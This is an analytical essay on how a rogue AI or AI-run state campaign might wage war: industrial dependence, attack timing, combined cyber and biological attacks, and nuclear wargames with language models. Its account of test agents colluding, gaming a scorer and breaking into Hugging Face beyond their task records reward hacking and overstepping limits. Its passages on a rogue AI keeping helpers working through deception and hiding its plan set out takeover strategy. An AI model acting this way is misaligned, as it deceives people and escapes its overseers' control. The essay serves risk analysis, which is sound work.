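The objection from supply chains is harder to answer with Binder's method. His tables record purchases in dollars, but a robot can't work without its gearbox, however little the gearbox costs. His general reply to bottlenecks is that people can fill the gaps. If machines can do 19 tasks out of 20, production can grow twentyfold before it needs more workers, because everyone freed from the other tasks can do the last one. This is a good argument about an economy at peace, but it fails for a rogue AI that is fighting the people who do the twentieth task. Such an AI needs every essential task automated, or a large number of people who keep working for it.

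The calculation also assumes an AI that can do any remote job a person can, at a competitive cost. Binder says current systems are not close to this. A state could benefit from partial automation, since its own citizens would willingly do the remaining work. The industrial argument therefore applies to state-run AI well before it applies to rogue AI.

Growing fast may also conflict with surviving a war. In an interview listed in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder discusses why cheap, disposable infrastructure would suit a fast-growing economy. A force that expected missiles would want to bury its power stations, spread out its factories and keep large stocks of spare parts, all of which would use up output that could have gone into growth.

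### Attacking before it can sustain itself

Writers who take seriously the idea of a rogue AI attack disagree about whether the AI would first need a complete physical base. The AI in *AI 2027* waits until robots have replaced human labour, while the AI in Clymer's story attacks about five years before robots outnumber human workers.

An AI might have good reasons to hurry, because each month of preparation is another chance to be discovered and its opponents would be growing too. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. Such growth favours waiting only if the AI controls more of it than its rivals do. If a government or a competing AI were building factories faster, the best time to attack might be long before the AI had finished preparing.

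But an early attack would put at risk everything the AI still got from people, including reducers, advanced chips, electricity and repairs. If a fifth of its robots fail each year and it can make no new ones, a fleet of 100,000 shrinks to about 33,000 in five years. The AI could slow this decline by stripping broken machines for parts, but the data centres it runs on would be ageing as well. The attack would also end its secrecy. Generous and colleagues fear that a rogue AI might be impossible to deter or threaten. This seems right for an AI that is only software and can copy itself, but much less so for one that depends on a few power stations and factories.

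An early attack could still harm people. An AI could wreck a country's power supply and then stop working a year later for lack of parts. An AI that must survive to achieve its goals has a strong reason to avoid that outcome, if it correctly judges how much it depends on those parts. An AI would have much less to lose if the destruction itself achieved its goal, or if it expected its developers to shut it down anyway.

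An AI could also choose a course between waiting and open war. It could attack only those who threatened it and still trade with everyone else, or it could keep power workers and chip engineers at their jobs through payment, deception or fear. So the disagreement about timing is partly about how many people an AI could keep working for it once a war had begun. The drone war in Ukraine and the estimates of robot production provide little evidence on that.

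## What would it take to combine these attacks into one campaign?

Combining the attacks could let one make up for another's weakness. Persuasion rarely moves people who are determined to resist, an epidemic leaves survivors who know they are under attack, and a robot army needs industry to build and supply it. But a combined campaign also has more steps, needs more helpers and leaves more traces, so it is not necessarily more dangerous than its strongest part alone.

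### What a second attack adds

A second attack can hide the first, weaken the response to it or reach people it missed.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* offers some evidence on how well an attacker could hide its role. It reports on seven games that the American research institute ran between June 2025 and April 2026. Players acted as senior national security officials in a scenario where China stirred up American anger about AI and then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. They struggled to decide in time who was responsible, because they could not easily tell protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage apart. This ambiguity was part of the scenario, so the games are better evidence of how people handle it than of how easily an attacker could create it. A rogue AI might gain even more from such confusion than a state would, since governments would probably suspect each other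 first.

A cyberattack can weaken the response to a separate emergency. On 11 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, hackers linked to Iran wiped nearly 80,000 devices at Stryker, an American medical technology company. Emergency crews across Maryland lost the system they used to send heart readings to hospitals, according to The Cipher Brief's *Iran's Digital War Machine Targeting U.S. Infrastructure*. The same loss would probably cause more deaths during an epidemic.

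The clearest example of reaching people whom an earlier attack missed is fictional: the drones that follow the epidemic in *AI 2027*.

Whether combining attacks raises the odds of success depends on whether the attacker needs all of them to work or just one. Suppose three attacks each have an independent 50 per cent chance of working. The attacker succeeds 87.5 per cent of the time if any one is enough, but 12.5 per cent of the time if all three must work. Most of the published stories are closer to the second case. Agent-5, for example, has to win officials' trust before it gets its robots, and it needs the robots before it can do without people. Even when one success would be enough, a failed first attack warns the defender and makes the others harder.

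Attacks can also interfere with each other. When the United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, cyberattacks stopped the services of Iranian news agencies, and the Israeli intelligence service Mossad opened a Persian-language Telegram channel to address Iranians directly. Al Jazeera's *سلاح أمريكا السري الذي عطل دفاعات إيران* reports these details and treats the hacking and the air strikes as a single operation. But most Iranians probably couldn't read the channel, because internet connectivity had fallen to 4 per cent of its normal level.

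### Software as the link to the physical world

Cyber operations, which break into computers to spy or cause disruption, could support every other part of the campaign. They can supply stolen files for blackmail, disable a hospital's records or blind a radar. They are the most natural starting point for a rogue AI, because it is software and can carry them out without a physical body.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI systems can do this without human help. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take people about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

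According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a month later a newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, finishing 3 times in 10 would take a success rate of about 96.3 per cent at each step, and 6 times in 10 about 98.4 per cent. A small gain in reliability at each step can therefore double the chance of finishing a long chain, although each model made only ten attempts, so some of the difference between them may be luck.

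A second test, "Cooling Tower", comes closer to the physical world because it includes the kind of computers that control industrial equipment. In April the model got stuck in the office part of the network, but the newer version completed the test in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI gave the models initial access to small networks with no active defenders and did not penalize them for setting off alarms. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that tests now need active defenders because the simpler ones have become too easy for AI.

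Real attackers have also started to delegate more to AI. Experts at a July 2025 roundtable mostly agreed that attackers' use of AI had been "incremental, not transformative", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026). Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to break into nine Mexican government agencies and compromise some 400 million records. The attacker set the tasks and left the AI to work out the steps in between, according to The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*. The newspaper also describes a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations, including some that ran critical infrastructure. The group's lead agent split up hacking jobs and assigned the parts to other agents.

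### Why cyberattacks have rarely decided a conflict

Cyber weapons have almost never decided wars, although governments have had them for years and theorists have long expected them to. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, gives three reasons. Attackers cannot confidently predict the effects of their operations, complicated secrecy rules hinder them, and they have too few experts to carry out sophisticated attacks on a large scale. Sulmeyer argues that AI will have the most effect on the last of these, by supplying expert labour, and so greatly expand what cyber operations can achieve.

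The AISI results support the part about labour. Secrecy rules are mainly a problem for governments, since small groups and rogue AIs don't have to deal with security clearances. That leaves prediction, which matters more in a combined campaign than in a single attack. For example, if aircraft are due to cross a border when a radar fails, the pilots' lives depend on the radar failing on time.

Human planners have combined attacks best at the start of a war. RUSI, a British defence institute, notes in *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* that cyber effects in Venezuela and Ukraine mattered most at the beginning, when conditions were more controlled. An American general said that US Cyber Command had moved first against Iran too, then kept adding effects for the first 57 hours. An AI that found new weaknesses faster than defenders could close them might keep up the pressure for longer. No public test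 has shown whether an AI could do this against a prepared enemy.

Disease would make the timing much harder. A missile lands within minutes and many computer failures last for days, but an epidemic grows over weeks at a pace the attacker cannot set in advance. A planner who wanted all three to coincide would have to hold some back and hope nobody discovered them in the meantime.

Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cybersecurity policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is more sceptical than Sulmeyer. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, he argues that AI makes attacks more efficient but not necessarily more effective. He considers AI weak at the creativity and deception that the most ambitious operations require, but good at spotting patterns quickly, which helps defenders. Attackers also face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. If people supervise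 the AI closely enough to keep it on target, they give up much of its speed.

He does expect attackers to have the advantage until defenders catch up, so the disagreement is partly about how long that will take. A campaign that needed this advantage for only a week might succeed before then.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence on whether many AI agents can coordinate an attack is the break-in at Hugging Face, which no person intended. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, with some safeguards turned off to measure what the models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Through an oversight, some had tasks with no solution, and while looking for a way to cheat, they discovered they could leave messages for one another.

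METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly took part. OpenAI says in its technical report that two models were involved, mainly an internal research model it never meant to release. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents got into parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's service and copied four private collections of code. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it with the break-in the next day.

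METR infers that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks. Stealing the answers seems to have mattered less. OpenAI describes the agents' actions more broadly, as a by-product of trying to solve the test. Neither explanation involves a wish to hurt people. But the agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, because they thought it would be useful and were inclined to help their "peers".

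METR's account has limits. Its three investigators had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published version, although METR says it noted wherever this affected anything important.

The incident was far from a war. The agents damaged the security of computer systems from machines that OpenAI owned, powered and could switch off. They had no weapons or factories and no need to recruit anyone. They were trying to get a passing score and failed, since by 13 July they had not found a general way to fool the scorer. A large share of them stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine. Every central coordinator of the attack that METR had identified stopped that day, and activity fell sharply.

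Still, the agents divided the work among themselves within days, without anyone organising them. A person who wanted such a group could start with better instructions and a clearer aim. OpenAI warns that attackers may adopt such collectives, and the Chinese-speaking hackers' lead agent was already a simple version of one.

Maschmeyer draws a more reassuring lesson, because the agents' 17,600 actions within four days made them easy to notice, and Hugging Face detected them almost at once with the help of its own AI. This is good evidence that a fast, careless attack attracts attention, but weaker evidence about an AI trying to stay hidden, since these agents were mostly focused on the scorer. They had also gained administrator-level powers over part of the company's systems before they lost access.

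### Copies as a general staff

A human headquarters loses time to rivalry, ambition and misunderstood orders. Copies of one model have the same training, interpret a message in much the same way and don't compete for promotion. If one copy stops, another can read its notes and continue the work. Whoever leads the copies also has to worry less about what each one stands to lose.

The agents in OpenAI's test showed some of these advantages. One coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and its recipients often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, 9 had received work that could be traced to that coordinator. Some agents gathered information for the group by running experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing. Others looked for agents with little working budget left and pressed them to volunteer.

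But the agents also duplicated each other's work and clashed over shared equipment, even after they had developed conventions for claiming a task or vetoing a step. A reader in the LessWrong forum's discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* quotes one agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

It is also unclear how much the agents cooperated because they were copies. They belonged to two models, and many of them faced the same impossible task in the same test. In a war, one copy might manage fuel while another ran propaganda, each with different information and a different measure of success. The fuel manager might want to keep a bridge that another copy wanted to destroy, and their identical training wouldn't settle the dispute.

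Copies are also likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose a war plan contains a fatal flaw that any one reviewer has a 10 per cent chance of missing. Three people who err independently will all miss it one time in a thousand. Copies that always err together will miss it one time in ten, however many of them review the plan.

Something similar happened in July. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to all their tasks. They didn't rely on this, because they believed the scorer would check how each agent had obtained its answer. Hundreds of them spent days trying to get around that check, and attacked another company in the attempt. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented the check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers. Their belief seems to have come from a published paper about the test, and it spread through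 the message board. Shared training may therefore not be the whole explanation, since people in closed groups make such errors too.

An attacker could reduce this problem by having several different models check one another's work. But models with different training might differ on the aim as well as the plan, which would bring back some of the friction.

### Keeping the plan secret

Every human helper could expose the plan. If each of 100 helpers independently has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that it stays secret is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. With 500 helpers, it is less than 1 per cent. A campaign that combines several kinds of attack is likely to need the larger group, because someone who can work in a laboratory usually can't also repair drones.

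The obvious way around this is to hide the plan from most of the helpers. Suppose only 10 of the 100 know about it, and each still has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, while the other 90 believe they have ordinary jobs and each have a 0.1 per cent chance. The plan then stays secret 83 per cent of the time, or 55 per cent of the time with 500 helpers, 10 of whom know. This large improvement depends on the assumption that ignorance makes people ten times less likely to give the plan away.

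Using helpers who don't know they are part of a plot may not keep it secret. They can't confess to it, but they have no reason to be discreet. They will talk about their jobs with friends, complain about a strange order or answer a tax inspector's questions honestly. Each may reveal only a harmless-looking detail, but somebody could put the details together and expose the attacker. Ignorant helpers also do worse work, as misled laboratory scientists would.

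The calculation also leaves out time. If each helper's risk is 1 per cent per month, even ten helpers who know the purpose have only about a 30 per cent chance of keeping the secret for a year. This is a serious problem for plans that require years of building. But real risks are rarely independent. If a single event, such as a police raid, accounts for most of the danger to every helper, the plan is safer than the formula suggests because the risks overlap.

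Replacing people with AI copies removes the risk that a helper will have a change of heart and call the police, though perhaps not entirely, since one agent refused to join the attack on Hugging Face. It also creates a different kind of evidence, such as the tens of thousands of messages that the 1,200 agents left and investigators could later read. Such messages expose a plan only if somebody understands them in time. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed agents using an earlier message board in late May, but the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still had not grasped its importance in early July.

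After the first visible attack in a campaign with several stages, unwitting helpers can realize what they have been helping with, and investigators have a reason to re-examine earlier oddities. If the later stages still depend on those helpers, the attacker has to finish before they realize this or find a way to keep them working once they know.

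## Would governments hand a war over to machines?

An AI able to coordinate a whole campaign would still need someone to put it in charge, unless it seized command. In a state-run campaign, political leaders would decide whether to trust a machine with their country's survival. Both armies in Ukraine already let software control the last seconds of some attacks. Whether governments would also let it direct operations over hours and weeks depends largely on how much speed matters in war and what they fear a rival will do.

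### The pressure of a faster enemy

The best-known argument that governments would hand a war over to machines comes from Paul Scharre's *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book *Four Battlegrounds*. Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. He begins by noting that the limits of the human mind let a commander direct only a few units at once, usually three to five, so armies divide soldiers into battalions, companies, platoons and squads.

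With four units under each commander, an order has to pass through seven levels to reach 10,000 soldiers. If each level takes five minutes to understand the order and pass it on, the last soldiers hear it after 35 minutes. An AI could instruct 10,000 drones at once and change the instructions as reports came in, so its opponent would keep responding to conditions that had already changed.

If such a force wins, other armies have to copy it or lose. Scharre told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, has asked what America would do if its rivals' machines made worse but faster decisions. The retired general John Allen and the entrepreneur Amir Husain call combat at this pace "hyperwar". Chen Hanghui, of the Chinese army's Army Command College, writes of a "singularity", after which people must hand most decisions to machines. Scharre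 expects conflict to speed up most in cyberspace, where nobody has to move or refuel anything.

As with AI advisers, leaders might never deliberately choose to hand over command. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a series of small, apparently sensible decisions, each saving time or money, could leave a government unable to remove AI from its forces without endangering the country.

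The argument from speed is strongest where a delay of seconds is fatal. Since the 1980s, warships have had automatic modes for shooting down missiles that arrive too fast for a crew to handle, though navies have seldom used them in combat. The argument is weaker elsewhere because much of a war is spent waiting. An army that needs six weeks to replace its shells gains little from choosing targets in a millisecond. Scharre himself expects the shift to take decades and calls a war beyond human control unlikely in the near or middle term.

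### A war too fast to stop

Even if leaders chose to start such a war, Scharre fears they might be unable to end it. In stock markets, trading programs that react within milliseconds have set off "flash crashes", sudden price falls that nobody intended. Weapons might do something similar. Suppose two fleets face each other in a strait. One side's software sees the other's drones spreading out, treats this as preparation for an attack and moves its own launchers. The other side's software treats that as preparation too, and responds. If each response takes two seconds, they can make 30 moves in the first minute, before either admiral has finished reading the first alert.

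Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices move too violently. Scharre points out that nobody can halt a war this way. Both sides have to stop at almost the same moment, because whichever stops first may lose its weapons to the other. Leaders also have to reach their own machines, and a drone without a radio, like some V2Us, could not receive an order to stop. This would matter much more for a machine that could hunt submarines for months than for a drone that will soon crash or explode anyway.

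Governments could build weapons that shut down unless a person renews their orders, say every hour. But an enemy could disable those weapons by jamming the renewal signal, and commanders who faced heavy jamming would want more time between renewals.

### Why commanders would hesitate

Scharre says that senior American officers generally want people to stay in control because they know AI sometimes gets things wrong. They have already seen errors with the Patriot air defence system, which can operate automatically and caused a couple of friendly-fire incidents in 2003.

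The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay made a more general case for caution in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They treat AI as a technology for prediction, which uses data to fill in missing information. A decision also requires judgement about what matters and how much. An AI might predict, for example, that destroying a bridge would cut the enemy's supplies by 80 per cent and trap 20,000 civilians. It cannot settle whether cutting the supplies is worth trapping the civilians, because that depends on what the government is fighting for. Prediction is also harder in war, where good data are scarce and the enemy is trying to deceive. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to help most with well-defined tasks, and expect human judgement to become more important as prediction gets easier.

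Their article predates AI agents that can write an entire plan, including a justification for its trade-offs. An officer in a hurry might accept that justification without asking whose priorities it reflects. Their point about values still holds, though. A government can write down some priorities in advance, but its aims tend to change as casualties mount or allies drop out, so it would have to keep updating the machine's instructions.

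Leaders also worry about controlling their own forces. An elected government would have to explain to voters why it had let a machine choose the targets. An autocrat might like an army without officers, since officers can stage coups, but he would then depend on whoever maintained the software.

Armies can also act faster without putting a machine in command. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette (2026) recommends that American forces look for uses of AI that draw on mass, deception, cyber resilience and mission command. Under mission command, a senior officer states the aim and subordinates decide how to achieve it, so fewer decisions have to pass up and down the chain of command.

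Governments therefore seem likely to hand over tasks where seconds matter and mistakes do little harm, and to keep choosing war aims themselves for as long as they can. A losing government would have the strongest reason to hand over more, because it would have less to lose if the AI proved unreliable.

### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have explored how AI might behave in command by having language models play national leaders in invented crises. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises an influential early experiment, which Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran in 2024 with five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4. The models could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model generated the consequences. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. They chose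 peaceful actions more often than violent ones, but most of them occasionally used extreme violence or nuclear weapons. Developers have since replaced all five.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate tournament of 21 games, in which three newer models led two nuclear-armed states. Both sides moved at once. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 per cent of games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

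| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened all-out nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0% | 75% |

GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game against the other models when the scenario set no deadline, but it escalated sharply and won three-quarters of its games when there was one. Games reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme nuclear action, and a rule that simulates accidents raised it to the maximum. Opponents backed down after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions.

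Payne concludes that the taboo against nuclear weapons did not hold the models back. The rules of his games probably explain part of this. In each turn, the side that escalates further gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead wins the game. A model that conceded while its rival attacked would therefore move closer to defeat. In some scenarios, the aggressor was also told that its opportunity might not come again. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for robust statistical confidence in all his findings. The games with deadlines also had different plots, so the deadline may not explain the whole change in GPT-5.2's behavior.

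A much larger study found far less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to questions based on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Each question asked for a single recommendation. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent.

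The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Payne counts games, while Jensen and colleagues count single decisions. An average game in Payne's tournament involved about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of all games would include at least one nuclear attack. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the rules, the rivalry and the choice of crises.

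In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) shows that models' recommendations depend heavily on the set-up. Nine models each advised a nuclear-armed country on one move against an opponent that could not retaliate, in a game where launching always guaranteed victory. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 per cent of runs under every condition, although it almost never recommended a nuclear attack in the study by Jensen and colleagues. When its side was already certain to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason only in English raised the English rate to 93 per cent. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refuse to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

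These experiments can't show how often an AI commander would use nuclear weapons, because the models were playing games or answering test questions, while an army would use a system with its own instructions, data and tools. The models' answers were also inconsistent. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer in all five attempts only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, it recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some attempts and something milder in others. Human advisers disagree too, and there were no human answers for comparison. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) did compare models with people, and its results are somewhat reassuring. Six models made choices similar to people's in the first rounds of four crisis simulations and mostly gave cooperative reasons, though their choices diverged from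 people's as the crises went on.

The experiments give governments good reason not to rely on a few successful trials. A model that is restrained in one test may escalate when someone adds a deadline or rewrites the instructions, and a real war would bring conditions that no test included.

### Nuclear warning and the fear of a first strike

According to Payne, nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions. But armed forces already use AI for logistics, intelligence analysis and decision support, so it can influence what a leader believes before deciding. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The exceptions are North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. A leader could keep this promise and still order an attack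 because of a machine's false alarm.

In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning that the United States had launched five missiles. He correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real American attack would involve far more than five. Scharre doubts that an AI would have done the same. No one has data from a real nuclear attack to train it on, and AI often performs badly in situations unlike its training data.

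The rarity of attacks also means that an accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. If the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, about 99 of every 100 alarms are false. Scharre recommends checking alerts with completely independent algorithms and data. If a second system were equally accurate and shared no errors with the first, an alarm from both would be real about 99 per cent of the time. Most of that benefit would disappear if the two systems made the same mistakes, as copies of one model tend to.

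People can also corrupt a warning system. In the 1980s a Soviet computer system called VRYAN estimated the likelihood of a surprise American attack from signs such as the amount of blood in blood banks. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, judged its agents by how much information they brought in, so the agents filled the system with worthless reports.

AI could also make a country doubt that it could strike back after an attack. Nuclear deterrence depends on some weapons surviving, which is why countries hide them on submarines and mobile launchers. If a rival can find and destroy 80 of a country's 100 mobile missiles, the remaining 20 are enough for a devastating reply. If better surveillance let the rival destroy 99, missile defences might stop the last one. The country's leaders might then decide to launch at the first warning, build many more missiles or give commanders in the field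 permission to fire. Scharre says that finding every weapon may be technically very difficult, but that the fear of losing them is already driving China to expand its arsenal.

Such fear might tempt a government to automate retaliation. Payne cites experiments suggesting that nuclear threats can seem more credible when an automated system backs them, because people have less control. This is the main reason to doubt that governments would keep their pledges in a severe crisis. Still, false alarms and vulnerable arsenals seem more urgent dangers than an AI with authority to fire, because they could lead to war even if every government kept its promise. A war that began in either way could grow far beyond the incident that started it.

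### What governments have agreed

Rules for other autonomous weapons are looser than the nuclear pledges. American officers often say that a person must stay "in the loop", but Scharre points out that this is not official US policy. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could meet that standard by deciding where and when to send a weapon that then picks its own targets.

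Governments have discussed international limits on autonomous weapons under a UN weapons convention since 2014, and in 2023 UN secretary-general António Guterres called for a binding treaty by 2026. No such treaty was in force by October 2026. Scharre considers a total ban unrealistic because the weapons are too useful. He thinks a ban on weapons that target people might be achievable, since they are less useful militarily than weapons against tanks or ships and many people find them more repugnant. The drones in Ukraine cast some doubt on this, because their software already recognises soldiers as well as vehicles.

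The United States and China have a first agreement on keeping people in control of nuclear decisions. Scharre would like Russia, Britain and France to join it, and all five countries to define "control". After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with Beijing, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In its statement, China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides planned another exchange by November.

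A channel like this could help prevent a flash war if officials could use it within minutes and the other side believed them. Being believed would be harder. In Payne's games, only the side that had an accident knew it was one, and real governments would have the same difficulty proving it.

### Sabotaging a rival's AI

Governments might also go to war over AI before any AI was ready to command. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to gain dominance through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Other states would have reason to stop a rival's superintelligence project because they would be at the rival's mercy if it controlled the system, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control. A government that expected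 sabotage might not start such a project.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses that begins with spying and escalates to secret interference with a model's training, open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, missile strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. They believe this is already the default situation, because AI projects are easy to sabotage and hard to protect. Building a large data centre underground could take three to five times as long, and would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees.

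To make the standoff safer, they also want governments to know what the other side would do at every step, put large data centres far from cities and allow inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service. They prefer cyberattacks to missiles. They see the standoff as a temporary way to gain time for better verification.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence has an important weakness. Mutual assured destruction threatens punishment for an attack that everyone would notice, while sabotage has to come before the dangerous event, based on what spies think a laboratory is about to do, so a government could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. It might also have little time to decide, because AI systems doing their own research could, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, compress ten years of progress into one.

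Secrecy creates another problem. Hendrycks and colleagues want every state's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, but they also recommend attacks that are hard to detect because training runs often fail anyway. After a failed run, the developer might overlook real sabotage or blame a rival for a software bug. Players in RAND's games had similar trouble assigning blame. Obvious sabotage, such as a missile strike on American or Chinese soil, could start the war that the policy was supposed to prevent.

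*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls the idea "compelling" but objects to a world in which great powers enforce limits on AI by threatening to attack one another. It proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

RAND's alternative also emphasises resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) warns against an all-out race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. It argues that the danger comes from the belief that the first to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Under the proposed strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces, even as those forces changed quickly. The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down.

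The two strategies conflict on whether to protect data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify them, because the owner of a project that nobody can sabotage might be tempted to seek dominance. Frelinger and Mueller want more resilience, so that an attack achieves less and a country that falls behind can still defend itself.

Which advice is better depends on how decisive a lead in AI would be. If the first country to build a superintelligence could disarm all the others within weeks, resilience would protect only that country. If the advantage was smaller or took years to turn into weapons, resilience would remove much of the reason to attack a rival's laboratories. It would not stop a rival from losing control of its own AI, a danger that sabotage addresses more directly. But a government confident that it could survive a first attack would have more time to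 think and less reason to let a machine decide how to respond.

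## Could such a campaign destroy or subdue humanity?

A war that its leaders could not stop might kill billions of people but leave survivors to rebuild. Killing everyone would be much harder, and even people who fear that outcome struggle to say how it would happen. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic because he thought AI companies were acting irresponsibly, said in September 2026 that he found specific scenarios very hard to convey, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*. A team at RAND had tried to work out such scenarios in 2025.

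### RAND's hypothesis

In May 2025 Michael Vermeer and his colleagues Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and scattered. As Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, not whether it would want to. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

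A single convincing scenario would refute such a hypothesis, but ruling out scenarios could never prove it, because a cleverer attacker might find another way. The team examined nuclear war, disease and deliberate heating of the planet, but not swarms of autonomous weapons, one of the two scenarios Maas and colleagues had studied.

### Warheads, disease and heat

The RAND team considered three ways AI might bring about a nuclear attack, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). A government could build AI into its nuclear decisions, an AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or an AI could take control of the weapons without permission. The team thought existing safeguards ruled out such an attack "at present", but said that could change if AI became part of nuclear decision-making or gained unauthorised access.

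Even if an AI fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, the team expected some people to survive. The explosions could not reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. The fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

A nuclear war could still kill an enormous number of people. *Extinction of the human species*, a research review by ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), cites a model in which a nuclear war between Russia and the United States kills more than five billion people, as smoke blocks sunlight and crops fail. Another group of modellers expects less smoke and milder effects. ÓhÉigeartaigh agrees with RAND that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but adds that it would leave the world much less able to deal with other threats.

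The team was less sure about disease. Vermeer calls a pandemic a plausible extinction threat and thinks an attacker could probably achieve nearly 100 per cent lethality. The report is more cautious, saying that the team could not determine whether a pandemic was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out. According to the Los Angeles Times, the report's scenario had people, rather than an autonomous AI, overseeing and carrying out the attack. The report is therefore weaker evidence about the rogue route than about the other two routes.

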